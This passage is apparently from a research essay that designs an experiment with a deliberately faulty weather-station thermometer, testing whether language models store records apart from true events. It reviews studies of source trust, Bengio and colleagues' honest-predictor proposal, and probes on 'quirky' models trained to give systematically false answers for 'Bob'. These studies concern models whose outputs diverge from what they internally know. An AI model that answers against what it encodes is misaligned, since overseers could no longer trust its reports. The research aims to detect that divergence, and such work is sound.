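Discounting the reading can produce nearly the right answer on a warm day, but on a very cold day it moves the answer in the wrong direction, because the average is warmer than the reading. Test days at −9 and −10 °C are therefore the best way to distinguish discounting from knowledge of the offset. If most test days were warm, a model that only discounted the reading could appear to have learned the offset.

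The experiment with TechNews and BusinessNews in *Taken out of context* also tested only which source a model would follow. The corpus showed which publication was right for 40 of the 60 chatbots, and the other 20 were for testing. GPT-3 gave TechNews's version for 60% of the test chatbots when the two publications were equally reliable, 92% when TechNews was right for three-quarters of the 40, and at least 98% when it was right for 90% or more. The model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to have it also behave as the more reliable source described were inconclusive.

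More recent evidence suggests that models have trouble rejecting even a source described as always wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes tests in which Gemma and Qwen answered multiple-choice questions after reading another predictor's answer and its stated reliability. Both models moved substantially towards that answer even when the stated reliability was 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options, or 0%, which taken literally rules the answer out. A stated reliability of 1% even produced a larger average shift than 5%.

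These models were reacting to a statement in a prompt, so the result doesn't show what they would learn from thousands of documents. But it is a reason not to assume that a model will apply a correction whenever it has the information to do so. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates estimating a source's reliability badly from making too little use of a correct estimate. In the valley, the experimenter can separate these failures by asking the model both how A's readings compare with the real temperature and how cold it was on a particular day.

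### Recorders that resemble one another

A corpus with only two stations can't show whether a model learns about each station separately or sorts stations into groups. Joshi and colleagues suggest that language models group sources that share beliefs or a way of writing, and that the groups include a truthful *persona*. If so, a model that recognizes the persona can answer truthfully on a subject without having learned which individual sources are right about it.

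Part of Joshi and colleagues' evidence comes from testing Alpaca, a 2023 chat model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe applied to Alpaca's activations before the model answered predicted somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised its share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on ordinary trivia questions to check whether practice at answering was enough, and found no gain.

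The model may have learned something simpler than truthfulness, such as answering "no". Joshi and colleagues point out that this is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, where many questions rest on a false assumption, so they also tested the models on misconceptions from another collection. Training on untruthful answers lowered the score from 54% to 31%, but training on truthful answers raised it only to 59%, a gain within the margin of error.

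Their arithmetic experiment gives more control over the data. In it, a small model extended an agent's habits to a new operator only when the other agents fell into consistent groups. A related test used four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. Again, the model's activations were a more reliable guide to whether it was about to give the true answer when two agents were truthful throughout and two were not. Performance was more erratic when each agent was truthful about a different set of operators.

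Joshi and colleagues note that the arithmetic is easier than real text in two ways. Each agent has its own token, whereas a model trained on internet text has to infer the author from the writing. The true and false answers are also equally easy to compute, which may not be true elsewhere. It isn't quite true in the valley, where copying A's reading takes one fewer step than correcting it.

The valley could also test whether the model learns errors shared by a group of instruments. Suppose that three stations use thermometers from the same invented firm, all reading 3 °C high, and that the corpus compares each of them with the pond. A fourth station uses the same make, but its documents never mention the pond. If the model subtracts 3 °C from the fourth station's readings too, it has learned something about the make. A fifth station with a different make and no pond evidence would show whether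 the model had instead come to discount thermometer readings in general.

### Source preferences in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment or Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result as the model inferring a source's reliability because that best explains the facts it has read. In the closest later training study, Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of sources made little difference, but the sources in their corpus never disagreed.

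Most recent work tests what models do with sources in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the versions, first with no sources and then with an invented source attached to each table.

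Schuster and colleagues measure how much the probability of one version changes when the sources are shown. If a model gives a date 50% without sources and 70% when a government registry supports it and a private person supports a different date, the registry's advantage is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any bias the model already had toward that date. The researchers used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models also tend to favor an answer for its position.

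All 13 models preferred a version with a source to one without. When both versions had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, sex or academic title had only a weak effect.

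However, repeating the less credible source's version could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

None of this shows that the models know which sources are accurate. The sources and facts are invented, so a model's preference for one source can't be right or wrong, and the models had no chance to learn from past mistakes. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its experiments attach labels such as "human experts" to opinions in a prompt, so they measure sensitivity to how a source is described. Its suggestions for future work include using sources with stable reliability that a model could learn.

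Models seem able to learn this within a prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* cites work by Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which models adjusted their trust in other agents based on past interactions. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly before the question, their model similarly learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others, including for new aliases. Giving the model both stations' logs and some pond reports in one prompt therefore tests a different ability from learning the same thing through training.

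These results do help with choosing names for A and B. Two invented villages would be safer than the National Weather Office and a hobbyist with a social media account, because a model might favor the Weather Office's readings before it had learned anything about the thermometers.

Asking the model which station it considers more credible isn't enough, because its answer can differ from the choice it makes between conflicting records. Schuster and colleagues compared such judgments with models' choices between conflicting tables, for 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models. In 139 of the 195 cases, the models showed a stronger preference in the same direction when asked directly. In 38, they showed a significant preference in the opposite direction.

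### Storing claims apart from facts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose using something like the full statement for nearly all training text. They want a predictor that estimates how likely a claim is to be true given all the evidence, rather than one that imitates what people would say. They argue that imitation could also lead a model to adopt the goals and deceptions of the people who wrote its training text.

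Before training, software would convert every source into one of two forms. A *communication act* records that somebody said something, with the source, the place of publication and the date. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that has been run, or a proven statement. Most text would take the first form. One example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would correctly record that the Society stated this in 2025, and the model would have to work out whether the claim itself is true.

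For each such record, the training method must also include a hidden variable for whether the claim is true, and the model has to estimate the probability that it is. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to improve because one fact can explain many claims. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that explains why textbooks, papers and product labels all mention it. A model without the fact would have to account for each mention separately. The date and author of each claim also help the model judge how reliable the source is.

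A user could then get a prediction of the record by asking what a source would claim, or an estimate of the event by asking what happened. If this worked, the model would represent both the record and the event by design.

The proposal has to ensure that the factual form refers to the world. A model could instead treat "it was 2 °C" as meaning roughly "most sources would give 2 °C". Bengio and colleagues reply that such a hidden meaning would fit the evidence as a whole less well and take longer to describe. In the valley, that reply depends on evidence from the pond, because A's log alone isn't enough to tell whether its readings match the air. It also works only if training favors compact explanations, which Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown.

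Bengio and colleagues present these points as assumptions that need testing. They suggest, among other tests, asking pairs of questions about the same claim, one in each form. The planted thermometer would suit this test well because the experimenter knows the right answer to both questions and the two answers differ.

The paper is theoretical. It specifies what the conversion into two forms must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it doesn't test experimentally whether current training methods would meet its requirements. The proposed predictor would not start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning one on data in the two forms could provide evidence about the approach. Anyone who can build the valley corpus could try this on a small scale.

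### When a faulty instrument counts as fact

Station A is a hard case for this scheme because its thermometer readings are direct measurements, so by the definition they could enter the data as factual observations. The mathematics assumes that every observation is true and relies on the conversion step to ensure it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the conversion may introduce rare errors, and they recommend flagging suspicious data and making more cautious predictions where errors matter. But every line of Station A's log contains the error, and no line looks suspicious by itself.

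The choice of form makes a large difference. Suppose a reader starts out 95% sure that A is accurate and gives 5% to the possibility that it reads 3 °C high. The pond freezes on a day when A logs 2 °C, which the reader considers 1% likely if A is accurate and 99% likely if it reads high. If the log entry is stored as a claim by A, Bayes' rule gives

P(A reads high | ice) = (0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%.

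A second such day raises this to 99.8%. If the entry is stored as the fact that the air was at 2 °C, the probability that it was at −1 °C is zero, and no evidence of ice can raise it. The reader would have to conclude that the valley's ponds freeze above 0 °C. If B's reading of −1 °C for the same air on the same day were also stored as a fact, the data would be contradictory and the probabilities undefined.

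The simplest remedy is to store what the instrument displayed. "The thermometer at Harrow Hill read 2 °C" is a true factual observation even if the thermometer is faulty, because it doesn't specify the actual air temperature. But the rule that adds a hidden variable for the truth, as Bengio and colleagues word it, applies to claims, and a thermometer doesn't make claims. A designer would have to extend the rule to instruments or treat each instrument as a speaker whose statements might be wrong.

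An experimenter could test how much the wording of the records matters by training two models on sets of documents from the valley that differ only in how they give A's readings. One set would say "it was 2 °C at Harrow Hill" and the other "the thermometer at Harrow Hill read 2 °C", with the same reports of ice on the pond in both. If only the second model learned to subtract 3 °C, the reports of ice would have had an effect only when the records mentioned the thermometer.

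## Questions that separate the three outcomes

After training, the experimenter can ask the model about the valley. On the day of the barn fire, one of the memorable days in the corpus, the air was −5 °C, so station A, at Harrow Hill, logged −2 °C. The documents about that day give only A's reading.

### Six questions about the barn fire

The last column of the table shows which outcomes predict the same answer. A question decides nothing between those outcomes.

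| Question | Reproduction | Correction | Double representation | Outcomes that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log:** complete "On the day of the barn fire, Harrow Hill recorded" | −2 °C | −5 °C | −2 °C | Reproduction and double representation |
| **Weather:** how cold was it at Harrow Hill that day? | −2 °C | −5 °C | −5 °C | Correction and double representation |
| **Other station:** what would B's thermometer have shown in the same air? | −2 °C or −5 °C | −5 °C | −5 °C | Correction and double representation, and sometimes all three |
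| **Flower:** was the valley flower open or closed? | Open, unless the model converts A's reading to B's | Closed | Closed | Correction and double representation, and sometimes all three |
| **Repair:** what would Harrow Hill have logged with a new, accurate thermometer? | −2 °C | −5 °C | −5 °C | Correction and double representation |
| **Accuracy:** is Harrow Hill's thermometer accurate? | Yes | Yes or no | No, it reads 3 °C high | Correction may agree with either |

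The log and weather questions together separate all three outcomes, though no single question is sure to do so. The other four test whether the model's answers describe the valley consistently.

A reproducing model could give either answer about B, because it may have learned how the two stations' readings differ without learning which station is right. The flower question has the same weakness, but it tests a combination left out of the corpus. The temperature at the time of the barn fire is right at the flower's threshold of −5 °C, so a model that puts it one degree too high will answer incorrectly. The experimenter should therefore include days when A logged −3 or −4 °C.

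The repair question works best alongside the log question. A reproducing model should answer −2 °C to both and a correcting model −5 °C to both. Only a model with double representation should change its answer when the thermometer changes. The repair question avoids the word "repair", which suggests a fault, although that hint alone wouldn't indicate which way to adjust the reading.

A correcting model might call A accurate. If it expects A to log −5 °C when the air is at −5 °C, its answers imply that A has no fault.

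Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a model that had just called the thermometer faulty could use that remark to work out the temperature. On the test days, the prompt already includes A's reading, so a model asked to complete the log could copy it. For that question, the experimenter can give B's reading instead and leave A's blank.

### Completing a sentence and answering a question

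The log question and the weather question call for different temperatures and different kinds of probability. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish the probability that a text continues in a certain way, the probability that a model gives a certain answer, and the probability that something happens in the world.

They give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model completing the sentence "The coin landed on" should match how often people write "heads" there, which may be more than 60% because "heads" is the more common word in such text. A model asked to guess the next toss should always say "heads", which makes it right 60% of the time. If it instead said "heads" at random 60% of the time and "tails" otherwise, it would be right only 52% of the time. The model should answer "60%" only when asked for the coin's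 chance of landing heads.

Wagner and Abend call the distribution that generates the training data the *source* and the one the user wants to know about the *target*. When the source is a corrupted version of the target, a learner that knows how the two are related can use the source to learn about the target. In the valley, the source is A's log, the target is the air temperature, and the relation is the 3 °C offset. Ordinary text distorts the target too. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

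How often a model gives an answer doesn't necessarily show how much probability it assigns to that answer. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes −5 °C 70% likely and −2 °C 30% likely. A model trained to give correct answers should answer −5 °C nearly every time, so getting that answer in 98 of 100 samples doesn't mean the model assigns it a probability of 98%.

The evidence for double representation should be a change in the temperature itself, from −2 °C to −5 °C, between the log and weather questions. A difference in confidence doesn't show that the model represents two temperatures. Wagner and Abend criticize earlier research that compared the probability of a word following "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability when the model was asked which word was most likely to come next. They expect these probabilities to differ even in an ideal model. Asking both questions about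 B as well shows how much the form of the question matters when record and event agree.

An experimenter who wants to know how certain the model is can ask it directly, for example, how likely it is that the air was below −3 °C. Wagner and Abend consider this the only common method meant to elicit the probability of the event, though they warn that it depends heavily on the quality of the model. Their argument is theoretical, and they admit that their three categories are coarse.

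### Can a model state a rule that no document contains?

To answer the accuracy question, the model has to put into words a rule that it could only have pieced together from many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) provides early evidence that models can do this.

In their best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents. Each document contained the distance or direction between a coded city and a known city. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer, and added up to 200 km of random error to each distance. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without including any of the documents in the prompt or allowing written reasoning.

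Across ten training runs, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had learned. When asked which food was common in the coded city, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, even though the four alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Four other tasks gave mixed results:

| Task | What each document showed | What the models could do afterwards |
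|---|---|---|
| Coins | One toss of a named coin | Tell which way a coin was biased |
| Functions | Mostly one input and output of a named function | Define most simple functions, but not all |
| Unnamed functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two functions | Identify the pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly |
| Hidden bits | Whether a sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Give the right value of a hidden bit an average probability of 80% |

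The function task is the closest to the thermometer, since A's log is the air temperature plus three. The GPT-3.5 models defined the function *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define *x* + 5. They often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3, so they seemed to have learned that the function added something small. Yet in another experiment they could define *x* + 883. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain why the models did better on *x* − 1 than on *x* + 5, and suggest that the difference may partly be noise. An offset of 3 °C might happen to be one that the model has trouble stating, so it would be wise to try others too.

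In the coin experiment, GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline at identifying which side a coin favored but couldn't distinguish a biased coin from a fair one, while GPT-4 could do both. So a model that wrongly calls thermometer A accurate may still answer correctly that it reads high rather than low. The experimenter should ask about direction and size separately, and ask the same questions about thermometer B to check that the model doesn't call every thermometer high. Treutlein and colleagues used a similar baseline, measuring how often a model gave one function's definition when asked about another.

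The models also overestimated the coins' biases. When a coin landed heads 80% of the time, they gave heads a probability of more than 90%. If the same happens with A, a model might output an offset larger than three.

GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than when trained on them, and prompting essentially failed on three of the five tasks. So a model that can't find A's offset from a few dozen documents in a prompt may still find it through training. But Treutlein and colleagues did not let the model reason about the prompt and made no special effort to improve the prompting method.

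None of these tasks included a recorder with a systematic error. The errors in the distances were random and centred on zero, so the models never had to choose between what was recorded and what happened. The experiments show that training can give a model a fact it can state and use, but the rule in the valley has to compete with thousands of documents that give A's readings without comment.

### Later evidence on hidden rules

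In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between apartments. Each character had five randomly chosen preferences, for example about ceiling height, which the training data never stated. When asked how much weight each feature carried, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their own choices, where 1 would be perfect. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

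Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. An experimenter could similarly train a model to report the offsets of other invented stations and then ask it about A. This might bring out knowledge that the model couldn't otherwise report, but it could also train the model to report an offset for every station, so the test would have to include B.

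In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary sentences about eight invented things. The only sign that two things belonged to the same category was that they shared more properties with each other. When a model learned a new property of one thing, it also gave that property a higher probability for the other member of the category than it gave to properties of things outside the category. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. Because every name and property was a made-up word, the models almost certainly couldn't have learned the categories earlier.

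The effect was weaker in larger models trained on the same amount of data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize individual facts quickly, which reduces the need to learn the categories. In the valley, a large model might memorize which of A's readings go with ice. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, GPT-4o could infer which fictional chatbot had produced a set of examples, while GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to. Testing several sizes of one model would be safer than assuming that size helps or hurts.

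### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can predict a record extremely well without having a coherent picture of what produced it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will output a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

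For its main experiment, "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, with each sequence starting with the origin and destination. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from that model's activations 91% of the time.

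But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed street maps from the routes their models generated, the results looked little like Manhattan. One map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. With detours at 10% of turns, it fell to 6%.

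"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" introduces two better tests. A model should allow the same onward directions after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination ahead, and different directions after routes that end in different situations. The model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 on treating equivalent routes alike. A model trained on random routes through the city scored 0.50 on that test and nearly perfectly on telling different situations apart, and it handled detours much better.

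In the valley, a reading of −2 °C from station A and one of −5 °C from station B describe the same air, so the model should answer every question about the weather the same way whichever reading is in the prompt. A reading of −2 °C means the air is at −5 °C if it comes from A and −2 °C if it comes from B. The pond is frozen at both temperatures, so a question about it wouldn't show whether the model distinguishes the two readings. A question about the flower would, because the flower closes at −5 °C and stays open at −2 °C.

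Vafa and colleagues' formal method covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so it doesn't apply directly to a collection of documents about the weather, but their warning still applies. If a model correctly gives the temperature during the fire as −5 °C but predicts that the flower was open, its answers don't fit any column of the table, and the experimenter should report that inconsistency rather than pick the nearest outcome.

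### Answers that mislead

The model may answer as a character from the valley. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a model to give 19th-century names for birds made it act more generally as though it came from the 19th century. Similarly, training on thousands of newspaper reports and diaries from the valley could lead a model to answer as a villager would. A villager who trusted the station would say −2 °C, so the model might give that answer even if it had the information to give the true temperature.

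To check for this, the experimenter can ask what the villagers believed the temperature was and, in a separate conversation, what a visitor with an accurate thermometer would have measured. If the answers are −2 °C for the villagers, −5 °C for the visitor and −2 °C when the question names nobody, the model is probably answering the plain question as a villager. Questions about the present year or the model's own identity can also show whether it has taken on a character. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model asked for the "real" temperature may act like a detective who suspects a trick, in which case it should also reject B's readings.

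A model's answer may come from the wording of the prompt, because models tend to favor words and numbers that already appear there, even irrelevant ones. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that larger models in two families were better at ignoring false claims in a prompt but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. On a test day, a model may therefore answer −2 °C because that number appears on A's log page in the prompt. To check for this, the experimenter can add an unrelated number to the prompt, such as the price of a sheep, and see whether it turns up in the answers. The flower question avoids this problem because its answer isn't a number, and the memorable days avoid it because their prompts contain no reading. Rewording the questions and shuffling any answer options would also help.

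Earlier knowledge can be harder to rule out. When Treutlein and colleagues used Ankara as a hidden city, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, which is larger and better known, even when the training data gave distances to nearby Turkish cities. In the valley example, a model may have already learned that badly placed thermometers often read high in sunshine, and so may subtract a few degrees. Asking the untrained model the same questions would reveal some of this. A stronger check is to have A read 3 °C *low* in half of the training runs. In those runs, a model that relies on its earlier knowledge of thermometers would adjust the readings in the wrong direction.

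A model that reasons before answering could also reach −5 °C without having stored the offset. It might recall several reports of ice on days when Harrow Hill logged 2 °C, conclude in writing that the station reads high, and subtract three. In that case, training would have stored the evidence, but the model would have drawn the conclusion only when asked. The experimenter should therefore ask every question once with reasoning allowed and once with the model restricted to a bare number or a single word. If −5 °C appears only with reasoning, the experimenter should report the two results separately, along with what the model wrote. Even a bare answer doesn't prove that the model stored the offset, because a model can do some calculation internally before its first word. Treutlein and colleagues thought this unlikely for their tasks, since the models did so badly with the documents in the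 prompt.

### How many questions to ask

Suppose the experimenter offers the model two possible temperatures, −2 °C and −5 °C, in random order. A guessing model will choose −5 °C half of the time. (A constant offset produces only one planted wrong answer, so this comparison avoids the flaw in pairwise scoring that inflated Krestnikov's early results.) To detect a model that chooses the true temperature 60% of the time, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard calculation is

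n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Only about ten questions would be enough to detect a model that chose the true temperature 90% of the time.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. Answers to twenty differently worded questions about the barn fire are not, because a model that has stored the day's reading incorrectly may get all of them wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same event is 0.2, the required number of questions grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8. The experimenter then needs about 931 questions, or 47 events with 20 questions each.

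Asking more questions about each event soon helps very little. With 100 questions per event, the experimenter would still need 41 events, and no number of questions could bring this below 39. The planned corpus has only 32 memorable days with A's readings. At 20 questions each, that is enough to detect a rate of about 62% but not 60%. The 400 test days are plenty. The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, so the experimenter should measure it in a pilot run.

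The experimenter needs more questions to tell whether the model trained with the pond chooses the true temperature more often than the one trained without it. If the underlying rates are 60% and 50%, each model needs about 388 independent questions. Giving both models the same questions can reduce that number, because some questions will be easy or hard for both.

### How many models to train

A test measures only one trained model, however many questions it has. A number called the *seed* determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the documents. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. This spread was larger than any effect of the data or training recipe that they had measured, and they had spent weeks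 building new training sets to explain differences that were probably noise.

They give a formula for the number of training runs needed in each group:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the difference to detect, and 1.28 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting it. With their σ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per group, and 3.2 points about 40. For the valley's difference of 10 points, the same σ would require about five runs with the pond and five without. Three runs of each are therefore enough for a first look but too few for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The estimate is rough, because three runs are very few for measuring σ and the spread in the valley could be quite different.

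Small models trained from scratch may vary much more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, again changing only the seed. The models' final losses were all within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on angles between cities in different parts. Accuracy on these new questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Models that failed the new questions often did just as well as the others on the familiar ones.

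If the same proportion of seeds, about one in twenty, worked in the valley, three runs would have an 85% chance of producing no successful model. An experimenter could easily conclude that small models can't infer A's offset, even though some seeds would have produced a model that can.

Other evidence suggests that such variation is unusual. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and finds that training usually went much the same way whatever the seed, with a few outliers. The valley may be closer to Yang and Park's experiment, though, because both test whether a model can use what it has learned in combinations it has never seen.

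Five fine-tuning runs from the same large pretrained model could agree closely and still be weak evidence about other models, because in most of the cases Yang and Park checked, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Most experimenters can't afford to pretrain a large model again, but they can repeat the fine-tuning on a second model from a different developer. Each run should also use new names for the stations, as Treutlein and colleagues did with their coded cities.

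## Looking for the event and the record inside the model

A model could answer −2 °C to every question about the barn fire even though its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, encode the true −5 °C. It could also answer −5 °C without storing that temperature anywhere, by working it out each time someone asks. The experimenter has to look at the activations to distinguish these cases.

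### How a probe is trained

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, which is 8,192 numbers long in the Llama model that Slocum and colleagues trained. The simplest probe for a temperature multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. To train the probe, the experimenter runs the finished model on many log pages and saves the activations from one layer at the last token of each page. A standard regression then finds the *w* and *b* that bring the estimates closest to the right temperatures. The model doesn't change. The experimenter tests the probe on new pages, then repeats the procedure for the other layers.

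A probe with 8,192 weights can fit a handful of pages perfectly even if the temperatures are made up, so the eight memorable days from station B are far too few to train one. But the experimenter can write thousands of new log pages to put in the prompt. As a check, the experimenter should train a second probe with the temperatures shuffled among the pages. This probe should fail on new pages, because shuffling removes the relation between each page and its temperature.

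### Why a constant offset defeats a simple probe

Suppose the experimenter trains a probe to predict the air temperature from the model's activations on pages of A's log. The logged number is on the page, so the activations almost certainly encode it. The probe can recover that number, use *b* to subtract three, and be right every time. It would work equally well on a model that had learned nothing about the weather, because within A's log the air temperature *T* and the entry *T* + 3 carry the same information.

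Training on both stations doesn't help. The station's name is on the page too, so a probe can learn

estimate = logged number − 3 × (1 if the station is A, 0 if it is B),

which is still only a weighted sum. The probe would have learned the offset from the temperatures the experimenter supplied, whether or not the model knew it.

The remedy is to train the probe only on B's pages, where the entry and the air temperature are always equal, and then apply it unchanged to A's pages. The probe has had no chance to learn the offset, so any offset in its estimates must come from the activations:

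| A logs | Air temperature | Estimate if the probe reads the logged number | Estimate if the probe reads the air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 °C | 6 °C | 9 °C | 6 °C |
| 2 °C | −1 °C | 2 °C | −1 °C |
| −2 °C | −5 °C | −2 °C | −5 °C |

The score should be the average difference between the estimate and A's entry, which is 0 in one case and −3 in the other. Correlation, a common score for probes, would be perfect in both cases.

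A probe trained only on B's pages has not learned to ignore station names, because B's is the only one in its training data. The activations for "Harrow Hill" might therefore shift every estimate by −3, or by some other amount, for reasons unrelated to the weather. Training the probe on several accurate stations would reduce this risk. The experimenter can also apply the same procedure to the model from the run without a planted error, where the shift should be zero, and to models from runs in which A reads 3 °C low, where it should be +3.

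The strength of the evidence also depends on what the model is doing when the experimenter reads its activations. If someone has just asked how cold it was and the model is about to answer −5 °C, a probe that finds −5 may only be detecting that answer. Finding −5 while the model is about to write −2 in A's log would be much better evidence that it represents both the actual temperature and the recorded one.

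### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

The largest test of this kind of transfer comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". There were 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with its own rule for Bob's errors. For example:

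| Question | Bob says yes if |
|---|---|
| Is this the sum of the two numbers? | It is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | It lies east of Greenwich |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the largest city in the region |
| Did this person write this book? | The first name is right |

Bob's errors in sums are similar to the thermometer case, because the wrong answer can be calculated from the right one. His other errors depend on something besides the truth, such as a city's longitude.

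Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of the 12 sets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They then trained probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. To find out which one each probe had learned, they tested the probes on Bob's questions, where the two answers can differ. In one summary, they counted only the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, so that a probe couldn't score well by detecting Bob's answers.

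They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance. They then calculated how much of the gap between two reference probes each method recovered:

gap recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions, and the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's questions. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them.

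In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can check only the easy answers. The average floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. This method adds each possible answer to the question in turn and gives the probe the activations from both versions. It recovered 81% of the gap on Bob's sums but only 49% on his subtractions.

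On Bob's questions, probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over chance, on the kind of question it was trained on, was at least 95% of its highest value at any layer. This rule doesn't require any of Bob's questions, so an experimenter can apply it to station B's pages before looking at station A's.

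### Checks and weak cases

A probe with random weights can also score well by luck, so Mallen and colleagues built a baseline from ten million random probes. They chose each probe's sign so that it did at least as well as chance on Alice's easy questions. Some of these probes separated true from false reasonably well on Bob's hard questions. A moderately good score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and an experimenter should check how many random probes do as well.

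On the question sets about capitals and authors, the models hardly learned Bob's errors, so the floor and the ceiling were nearly equal and the share of the gap recovered became meaningless. For the best method, it was −103% for capitals and −276% for authors. On a set of science questions, the models' behavior also differed little between the two names, and the best method recovered only 40% of the gap. In the valley, the experimenter should first confirm that the model continues A's and B's logs differently, because otherwise there is no gap for a probe to recover.

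The results also depended on how the models were trained and how the questions were worded. The best method recovered 76% of the gap in models trained with LoRA and 69% in models whose parameters were all retrained. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the questions for one model, the best method slipped only from 87% to 83%, but two methods that use no labels fell from around 60% to almost nothing. These two methods search for a direction in the activations that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation. They had the advantage of rarely tracking the model's output instead of the truth, but with the standard wording they recovered only 54% of the gap on average, and even less when their training set included Bob's questions.

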